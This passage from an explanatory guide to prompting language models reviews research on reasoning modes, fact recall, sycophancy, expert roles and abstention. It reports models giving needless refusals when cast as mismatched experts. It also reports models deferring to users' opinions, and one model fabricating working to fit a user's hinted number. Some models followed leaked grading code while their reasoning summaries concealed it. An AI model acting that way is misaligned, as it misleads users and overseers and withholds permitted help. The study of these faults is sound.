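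Code is also the better choice for exact operations on text. Larni and colleagues asked models to copy the characters between two given positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time with four examples in the prompt. They also asked models to calculate the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one word into another. One model scored 89%, but none of the others exceeded 43%. The researchers recommend ordinary code for both tasks. The same reasoning applies to sorting a long list or adding up a spreadsheet column.

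Being able to run code won't help a model much if the hard part is finding the method. When Żywot and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B direct access to tools, including one for running code, but left thinking off, its score on the competition problems rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%. Contestants have to solve these problems without a calculator, so long arithmetic is rarely the main obstacle.

### When reasoning replaces a tool

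Thinking can also lead a model to skip a tool it needs. Żywot and colleagues describe a computational problem that Qwen3-8B solved by running code when thinking was off. With thinking on, it reasoned through the problem without running any code and gave a confident wrong answer. In another case, the model reasoned that it couldn't reach an online document and gave up without searching. In a third, it recalled a likely answer first and then searched for confirmation, when a neutral query would have found the right one.

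These are individual examples from one small model, and they don't show how often such failures happen. Overall, thinking improved tool use. On 165 tasks for AI assistants, many of which need a web search or an attached file, it raised the same model's accuracy from 15.2% to 21.8% when the model could use tools directly. In a version of the system that passed tool requests to helper models, Qwen3-8B without thinking tried 15 times to use a video tool that didn't exist, but with thinking it found the line of dialogue it needed with a single web search.

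Turning thinking off is therefore a poor way to make a model use its tools and can have the opposite effect. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 with thinking off may skip a necessary tool call if the developer has also requested output in JSON, a structured data format. It makes more sense to leave thinking on, name the tool in the prompt and check that the model used it. If a reply mentions a calculation but shows no sign that code ran, the model may have done the arithmetic itself.

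### Asking for just the answer

Users who want a quick reply often tell the model to skip the explanation. Lei and colleagues found that models frequently reason anyway, which they call "thinking inertia". With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote at least one step of inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. They used GPT-5.5 to label whether a text contained such a step, and its labels matched those of five human reviewers 98.8% of the time on average.

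The researchers then added a stricter instruction, "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." The table shows how often the six models still wrote out some reasoning:

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, plus the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5% | Under 1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% |

Accuracy changed little on the yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On the open-ended questions, it fell by about 15 points on average across the five models whose thinking can be turned off completely. All the open-ended questions were mathematics problems, so the need to calculate may explain the difference better than the question format does.

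To isolate the effect of format, Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same set of mostly mathematical questions in three formats, with thinking off. The model reasoned visibly in 37% of its responses when it only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87% when it had to choose from several options, and 90% when it had to produce the answer itself. Format therefore mattered mainly when the question gave the model a proposed answer to check.

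In a further test, the researchers began the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open box, so the model had to answer at once. For the four models they tested this way, average accuracy on the open-ended questions fell from 84% to 33%. The scoring somewhat overstates the drop, because only the first box counted, even if the model corrected itself afterwards. Still, the result fits the earlier account of why written steps help.

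Asking for a short answer is safer than asking for no reasoning. "Answer directly" suits a yes/no question or a simple lookup. For a calculation, "Work this out, then give only the final figure" requests an equally short result without discouraging the steps. Lei and colleagues didn't test that wording, but it avoids the instruction that lowered accuracy. If thinking is off and the model shows a few lines of working anyway, it is better to leave them in and skip to the last line.

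## Using reasoning to recall facts

When asked what year the US National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, gave the wrong year (2019) with reasoning off and the right one (2018) with reasoning on. Yet the question requires only recalling the year from the model's weights, with no intermediate steps to work out. The reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that the model had no tool to run.

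Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, describe this case and propose two explanations for such gains. The extra tokens may give the model more computation, and writing down related facts may help it recall the answer.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

The researchers tested three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions from many fields, taken from SimpleQA-Verified, and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions set follows four templates, which ask who makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a work and whom a person married. The models had no web access, and the researchers collected up to 100 answers to each question with reasoning on and up to 100 with it off.

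They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If c of 100 answers to a question are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(100 − c, k) / C(100, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A question that the model gets right twice in 100 tries has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 19% and a pass@50 of 75%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a high k shows whether the model can produce the answer at all. If reasoning only made likely answers likelier, the results with and without it would converge as k grows. Instead, reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap often widened. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k.

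With a hundred tries, a model can get some answers right by luck, especially years. But reasoning also helped on the four EntityQuestions templates, which the researchers chose because they have too many possible answers to guess easily. The benefit was not clearly larger on SimpleQA-Verified questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning, although that group was small. The gains therefore seem to come mainly from better recall.

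### Filler in place of reasoning

To test computation without content, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. The model then answered as usual. The table shows its accuracy on a single answer:

| Question set | Reasoning off | Filler | Normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | about 28% |
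| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | about 57% |

The last column leaves out a few questions, so the comparison is rough, but filler seems to account for most of the gain when the model answers once. Over many samples, no amount of filler matched normal reasoning.

A single "Let me think." helped less than the full-length filler, so the gain doesn't come only from switching to thinking mode. In the Pennington case, the model gave the right year with the long filler but not with the single sentence.

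Filler gives a model more token positions at which to compute in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps. The researchers fixed the filler text in advance, so it couldn't carry results forward as written-out yearly balances do. Their suggestion that filler lets a model get past the depth limit of a single pass is therefore doubtful.

More filler eventually hurt. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

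### Related facts as a bridge

The reasoning in these experiments mostly listed candidate answers, recalled related facts or described how to search, and rarely derived anything. To test the facts on their own, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract them from the reasoning and remove any that revealed the answer. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off. This recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning and worked considerably better than filler of the same length. When the researchers turned thinking on and replaced the reasoning with the list of facts, the list matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions and used far fewer tokens.

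One question asked for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then deleted the tenth king from the list and gave the model the other nine with reasoning off, and it still answered correctly. When they gave it filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. A list of nine kings may be an unusually strong aid, because it lets the model answer by continuing a familiar sequence.

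Some facts could still have mentioned the answer without linking it to the question. Removing every fact that contained the answer reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still helped more than filler.

### Invented facts in the reasoning

When a model recalls related facts in its reasoning, it can invent some of them. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each recalled fact with a web search. When all the facts in the reasoning were correct, 41.4% of the final answers on SimpleQA-Verified were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

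Hard questions could explain much of this, since a model that knows little about a subject tends to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared answers to the same question. They plotted accuracy when the reasoning contained false facts against accuracy when it contained only correct ones. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. A slope of 1 would suggest no difference, so the effect is much smaller than the raw figures imply. Even these slopes may overstate it, because some points rest on as few as ten answers, and such random error also flattens a fitted line. A false fact in the reasoning is a good warning sign, but it may not have caused the wrong answer.

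### Stored facts and missing ones

If reasoning improves recall, it should help with facts that the model has encoded in its weights and do little for facts it hasn't. Calderon and colleagues tested this with WikiProfile, a benchmark that measures encoding and recall separately. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The figure was only 5 to 20% for facts they hadn't encoded, and those successes may be educated guesses, inferences from other facts, or facts that the encoding test missed.

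Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on questions that reversed the order of the source text and 12 on those that followed it, which nearly closed the gap between the two types. Thinking also made the models' answers to the same question more consistently correct, so the gain doesn't come from a wider spread of guesses. Frontier models still failed to recall 11 to 12% of all facts with thinking on.

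Reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from both the weights and the context. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, put this as a lower bound on the probability of failing to give the right answer:

P(failure) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

Here m is the number of equally likely answers, and I is the information that the trained model contains about the right one. For a birthday that never occurred in the training text, I is zero and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since a random guess fails 99.7% of the time. Reasoning only processes what the model already contains, so it can't increase I. When the fact is stored but hard to recall, the bound allows reasoning to improve accuracy substantially.

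A question about something invented is the clearest case of a missing fact. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as the "Delta Air train crash", and asked models about them. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, treated only 4% of the invented events, works and places as real when asked whether they existed, but it answered 68% of the time when the question assumed they existed and asked for a location.

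Reasoning models generally invented more than the other models in this test. But the comparison is between different models, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. In the runs that finished, GPT-OSS-20B invented less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort.

### More thinking and more answers

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether longer thinking improves recall. They gave 14 reasoning models three sets of knowledge questions at several levels of effort, without search. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. For most models, longer thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy was almost the same.

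Wrong answers often increased as models reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, the question set from which SimpleQA-Verified derives, GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B's share rose by 25 points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers, but in 93% of the cases where it avoided an error, it did so by declining to answer rather than by answering correctly.

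This need not contradict the earlier results, which compared reasoning with no reasoning, because Zhao and colleagues mainly compared more reasoning with less. When they turned thinking off, accuracy fell for most models. The table shows their SimpleQA results with thinking off (or, for GPT-5, at its minimal setting) and with a modest amount of thinking. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

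| Model | Thinking | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 90% |

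With thinking, GPT-5 improved in every respect. Gemini 2.5 Flash got more questions right, but mostly because it answered more of them, and its answers were about as unreliable as before. Qwen3-8B recalled no more facts, but it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers because it declined more often. Judged by accuracy alone, Gemini improved a lot and Qwen didn't improve, but someone who acts on whatever answer they get might prefer the change in Qwen.

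Longer reasoning can also lead a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have declined. Asked when an AI association had honoured a researcher, GPT-OSS-20B declined at low effort. At high effort, it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", inventing support for the year, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that wrong answers on SimpleQA first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. But the high-effort reasoning was over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens, not fewer. The figures do show that the model kept writing long after it first reached a wrong answer.

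A model's greater readiness to commit to an answer can sometimes help. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Qwen3 models were asked to spot false statements. With thinking on, they answered "uncertain" less often and caught more of the errors.

### Right answers that thinking overturns

Reasoning can improve a model's average accuracy while making some of its correct answers wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3 models' answers to the same questions with thinking off and on. For the version with 8 billion weights, thinking changed 11.7% of all answers to trivia questions from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong, a net gain of 4.2 percentage points. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, it corrected 9.4% and made 8.1% wrong, a net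 gain of only 1.3 points. The version with 32 billion weights showed a similar pattern.

One question was which country administers Christmas Island. The model correctly said Australia when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The researchers found that the reasoning behind such reversals often contained phrases like "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure".

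The 7.5% overstates the harm from thinking because, like the gains and losses from search, it includes chance variation between runs. Wang and colleagues also counted "I don't know" as wrong, so some of the spoiled answers may have been refusals. When the quick answer and the reasoned one differ, neither deserves more trust until a source confirms it.

### Listing related facts, or searching

For a simple factual question, the evidence favours leaving thinking on without raising the effort above an ordinary level. GPT-5 doubled its accuracy on SimpleQA with an average of fewer than 500 reasoning tokens. Asking for reasoning in the prompt helps about as little here as it did on the graduate science questions. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to trivia and Google questions for four reasoning models, including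 GPT-5.2, and recall improved by an average of 0.8 points. Forcing the models to leave their thinking empty lowered recall by 6.9 points.

A more specific prompt asks for related facts first:

> Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester? First list up to five facts you recall about the club and about bands that started in Manchester. Mark any fact you are unsure of. Then name the band, or say "I don't know" if nothing you recall points to one.

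None of these experiments tested this exact prompt. In *Thinking to Recall*, the helpful facts came from reasoning the model wrote without such an instruction, and another model cleaned up the list. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested a general request for step-by-step reasoning on factual questions, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The request helped, but inconsistently across models and question sets. The prompt above is therefore most likely to improve recall when thinking is off or unavailable.

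When thinking is on, asking the model to list the facts it recalls is useful mainly because the user can check them. In a simulation by Gekhman and colleagues, keeping only answers whose recalled facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A false fact in the list is therefore a reason to distrust the answer. A list with no errors is only weak evidence that the answer is right, because most answers on SimpleQA-Verified were wrong even when every recalled fact was correct.

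Checking five facts usually takes longer than looking up one answer, so a user who can search should normally do so. Listing facts makes more sense when search is unavailable or the question is confidential, and when the fact is probably in many texts but the user is asking about it from an unusual direction. But if the treasurer asked the model to list facts about the village before giving the library's opening date, the list might only make a guess look well researched.

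Extra reasoning is more useful when the model has something to read. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 200 questions about facts that are hard to find online. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. If a fact is hard to find, the user should turn on search before raising the reasoning effort.

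## Wording the question and testing whether the wording matters

Suppose the village treasurer asks, "I worked out that 8,000 euros at 3.7% a year will grow to 12,500 euros in eleven years. Is that right?" The correct balance is 11,930.44 euros, but 12,500 is now in the context. A user's opinion, hoped-for result or false assumption can therefore affect the answer much as a supplied document does. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. Other wording, such as telling the model it is an expert or offering it money, does little to improve accuracy in tests and has no comparably clear mechanism.

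### How far an opinion moves the answer

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added sentences such as "I believe the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model switched to that option. In one comparison, the model had answered half of the questions correctly, and the user suggested a plausible wrong answer to those and the right answer to the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 5.

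Opus 5 was also harder to correct. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 27%. In all four models tested, including two versions of GPT-5.6, a wrong claim had more influence when it seemed to come from a credible source than when the user merely believed it. Telling the model whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that much of this deference comes from models using the context as they ordinarily do, but giving too much weight to an unsupported claim.

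An opinion is most likely to change an answer that the model held loosely. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure how firmly a model holds its answer by

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

where p is the probability before anyone makes a suggestion. The suggestion can win only if it removes the whole lead. If the model gives its own answer 70% and the suggested one 10%, the lead is log 7, or 1.95. With 40% and 25% it is only 0.47. A suggestion that shifts the balance by 1 leaves the first answer standing and overturns the second. Users tend to ask about things that are hard to know, which is where a stray opinion can do the most damage.

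The exact prompt matters too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran an older Anthropic test on thirty models in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever switched to a wrong answer when the user wrote "I think the answer is (X) but I'm curious to hear what you think." When a black square had marked the correct option in earlier examples and then marked a wrong one, the model followed it 24% of the time. It followed leaked grading code even more often. These prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, whereas Shapira and colleagues asked for only a letter, so the figures aren't comparable. All thirty models followed some wrong hints. The newest GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often, but the summaries of their reasoning rarely mentioned the hint, so a user can't rely on those summaries to reveal it.

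In everyday use, the rate of sycophancy varies widely by subject. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

### Where the habit comes from

The usual explanation is that the people and automated judges who compare answers during post-training often prefer a well-written one that agrees with the user, so training makes agreement more likely.

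Two studies from late 2026 suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. After pretraining and learning from example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

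Yao and colleagues found that base models already follow claims in a prompt, and give a professor more weight than an unreliable source. But base models mostly keep their answer when the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. If the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones.

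Both studies used models with at most 8 billion weights, and developers of the leading models may train theirs differently. Still, the results are a reason not to use "Are you sure?" as a check, since a model may abandon a right answer merely because someone objected. Asking the original question again in a new chat is a better test.

### Working backwards from a hint

Anthropic's researchers have traced one such case inside a model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, so it divided the suggested 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true cosine is about 0.755, which makes the product about 3.78.

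When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for the hinted 4 or for the division by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the hint, the model changed its written steps to arrive at the new number. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 64, the model reached 8 regardless of what the user suggested.

This is one example from a small 2024 model, and the researchers could not trace why the model attended to the hint. But it shows how a worked solution can look like independent confirmation when the model has built it to fit the user's number. The treasurer should leave out the 12,500 euros, ask for the calculation (preferably in code), and then compare the figures.

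### False premises

A question can also take something false for granted. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. In a model, the false detail makes some continuations more probable, and an answer that accepts it reads more smoothly than one that objects. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in most of the altered news questions described earlier, even with search on.

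In mathematics, the false premise may be the statement the model is asked to prove. BrokenMath, a benchmark from October 2025, gives models false statements to prove. GPT-5, the strongest of ten models, tried to prove them in 29% of cases, according to the summary in *It agrees because you pushed back*. Asking the model to "prove this or give a counterexample" at least makes a counterexample a normal answer.

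Rewording can expose some of these errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) asked models each question in up to 30 equivalent ways. They call an error a semantic illusion if any version gets the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never admits uncertainty. The classification stabilized after about ten rewordings.

One or two rewordings may not be enough, however. For a typical semantic illusion, only about 13 to 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer, and some of those may have been lucky guesses, since a single right answer counted as a success. A user who doesn't know the answer also can't tell which version to believe. A change in the answer is a good reason to check it, but an answer that stays the same may still be wrong.

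### Leading and neutral versions

A neutral question leaves out the answer that the user expects or wants:

| Leading | Neutral | What the rewrite removes |
|---|---|---|
| I got 12,500 euros. Is that right? | What will 8,000 euros grow to in eleven years at 3.7%, compounded yearly? | The hinted result |
| I'm convinced the village should change banks. | Should the village change banks or stay? Use the two fee schedules below. | The user's conviction |
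| Why did the new opening hours reduce library visits? | Did library visits change after the new hours began? If so, what might explain it? | The assumption that visits fell |
| Show that this budget covers the roof repair. | Does this budget cover the roof repair? Show the sums either way. | The wanted conclusion |
| Are you sure? I think it's 30 days. | (In a new chat, with the contract attached) How much notice must the village give? | The objection and the earlier answer |

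The best direct evidence for such rewrites comes from *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into ten statements that varied in certainty and point of view. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version, and two of those models graded the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

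Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", which produced more than a plain statement. Part of the gap between questions and statements comes from the scoring, because a question gives the model no opinion to agree with. The topics also had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show that neutral questions make answers more accurate. Shapira and colleagues give some evidence on that point, because their models had answered correctly before a wrong suggestion misled them.

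Dubois and colleagues also left the statements as they were and tried three remedies. The table gives their estimates on a statistical scale where lower means less sycophantic:

| Remedy | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Have the model turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 0.16 |
| Have a second model write the question | −0.55 |

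Rewriting the question is also preferable because an instruction against sycophancy seems to make a model less likely to accept claims in general. When Shapira and colleagues added such instructions, the models became less sycophantic but also less likely to accept claims from reliable sources, and the two effects were closely correlated. A user who has real evidence should therefore keep it in the prompt, with its source, and leave out only the bare opinion. Presenting a guess as something "a professor said" is likely to make the problem worse.

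Neutral wording is hard to find because questions that sound neutral can still get very different answers. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about both options in each of 20 personal choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The models could answer only yes or no. They answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. Mentioning Willow in the prompt lowered this to 31%, while asking "Should I go with Luna?" raised it to 71%.

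Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the first question raised agreement by 24 points on average, to about 72%. Since Parikh tested both names, a model that never contradicted itself could have said yes at most half the time. The models must often have called Luna the better choice for a user who had settled on Luna, and Willow for one who had settled on Willow. This is defensible for a cat's name, because the owner's preference is a good reason to choose it, but it would be a serious fault in a choice between banks.

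### Asking for the case against

Another common remedy is to ask for the best case against one's view. This can bring up drawbacks or facts the user had overlooked. But the request also makes the model likely to produce an objection whether or not a good one exists. In the workplace chat experiment described earlier, models that reviewed single claims criticised even the valid ones.

The request is most useful when the user can check the objections. The treasurer could write, "Give the three strongest reasons not to change banks, and quote the line in the fee schedules that supports each." If the context contains no evidence, the model will probably still write a fluent essay for the opposite side. To check for this, the treasurer can ask for the case against changing banks in one chat and the case against staying in another. If both are equally persuasive, their persuasiveness doesn't help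 the treasurer choose, and only the facts in them are useful.

### Expert roles

Many prompts begin by assigning a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer." A role makes text in that style more probable, but it adds no facts to the weights or the context. The Wharton School group that tested "Think step by step" also examined whether roles improve accuracy. Knowledge at Wharton reports that they gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. Some prompts assigned the role of an expert in the question's subject, some an expert in a different field, and others a layperson or a child.

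The expert roles did not consistently improve on a prompt without a role, even when the expertise matched the question. The few improvements were small and limited to particular models. Telling the model to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Models given a mismatched expert role sometimes declined to answer because the question was outside their assigned field, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

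Roles may do some harm in smaller models. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that a short expert role lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. Such roles improved scores for writing and for extracting information, where format and tone matter. Hu and colleagues suggest that the role makes the model favour following instructions at the expense of recall, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

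Even so, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have often encouraged users to assign roles. This advice makes sense if the aim is to change how the answer reads. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, still finds roles very useful for tone and presentation. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 open-ended questions, using 38 expert roles. The roles made answers seem more expert and better structured, but less readable and less direct, and overall quality differed only slightly.

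In answers to factual questions, an expert tone without better content is a drawback because it makes guesses harder to recognise. It is usually simpler to describe the desired answer. For example, "Explain this to village councillors with no legal training, in two paragraphs" sets the tone without implying that the model knows more law.

### Payments and threats

Some users offer a model a tip or threaten it with a penalty. A model can't receive money, so any effect would have to come from associations in its training text. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested offers of payment on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The eight tasks came from experimental economics and included adding numbers, decoding letters and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model did each task 20 times under a neutral prompt and under prompts that varied whether they offered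 money for correct answers and whether they told the model to behave like a human. Neither the offer of money nor the instruction to behave like a human made a significant difference.

The models answered 3,680 times under each prompt, enough to rule out a large average effect. But each model gave only 160 answers per prompt, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 10 percentage points between prompts for a single model. Models also solved four of the tasks at least 90% of the time without any offer, which left little room for improvement.

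*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of promises and threats on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Offering money lowered its average performance score slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01. Threatening it with a loss of money made no significant difference. Both prompts led the model to rate its own motivation higher before the task, but neither improved its work. This is weak evidence about larger models or more extreme threats, but it gives no reason to add promises or threats to a prompt.

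### Testing a wording on one's own tasks

Someone who uses the same kind of prompt every week can test its wording. The treasurer might collect 100 questions about past reports and contracts that the village can already answer, and should ask every question in each wording, starting a new chat each time. The list of questions, model, effort setting, documents and search setting must stay the same. It also helps to mark the answers without knowing which wording produced them.

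Small differences usually mean nothing. If a model has accuracy p on n questions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy and 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, so a measured 80% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 72 to 88%.

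If each wording gets its own independent set of questions, chance affects both results. For a 3-point difference to equal its 95% margin, each set needs n questions, where

1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.03

This gives n = 1,366, or roughly 1,400 questions per wording. Even then, if the true difference is 3 points, the measured difference will exceed the margin only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below 3 points as above.

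Using the same questions for both wordings can reduce this number a great deal. Hard questions tend to be hard under either wording, so their difficulty cancels out, and only the questions on which the results differ matter. Let b be the share that only the new wording gets right and c the share that only the old one gets right. The number of questions needed is then

n = 1.96² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

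If b is 5% and c is 2%, the difference is again 3 points, but about 295 questions are enough. If the wordings disagree on 30% of the questions, the same difference requires nearly 1,300 questions, and pairing reduces that number only a little.

Most people will have far fewer questions, so they can detect only large effects. Suppose the treasurer tries both wordings on 30 questions and the results differ on six. If the new wording does better on all six, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it does better on five and worse on one, a result at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time, so the treasurer should keep whichever wording is easier to use.

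Repeated runs help too, but ten runs of 100 questions usually provide less information than one run of 1,000 different questions. If the model always gets 80 of the 100 questions right and always fails the other 20, repeating them leaves the standard error for questions of this kind at 4 points. If every question instead has an 80% chance of success on each run, ten runs cut the standard error to about 1.3 points. Real tasks fall between these cases. A few runs per question are usually worthwhile, but after that, adding new questions is better.

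If someone tests twenty wordings that make no difference, about one will still exceed the 95% margin by luck. Anyone who tries many wordings should therefore test the best one on a new set of questions before adopting it.

A result can also stop holding when the model changes. Parikh compared "Luna is the better choice, right?" with "Is Luna the better choice?" The tag "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5-Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Among Claude models, the effect went from +7 points in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Someone who had learned from the older models that "right?" invites agreement would be wrong about the newer ones. Yet in nearly all the models, old and new, "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?". The question set is worth keeping and rerunning after each new release, since Parikh's test cost only about a dollar per model.

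## Asking the model to admit uncertainty

Even a neutrally worded question is a request for an answer. When the model lacks the fact, most users would rather it say "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, than guess. A user can make abstention more likely by stating the consequences of a wrong answer, or can ask the same question twice and discard the answers if they disagree. Both methods reduce errors but also lose some correct answers.

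### Why models still guess after post-training

The theorem on facts seen once explains why a pretrained model makes errors about rare facts. Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage this. Most of them give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so even a guess that unlikely to be right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

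Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model can still score higher by inventing an answer than by declining.

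They also compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

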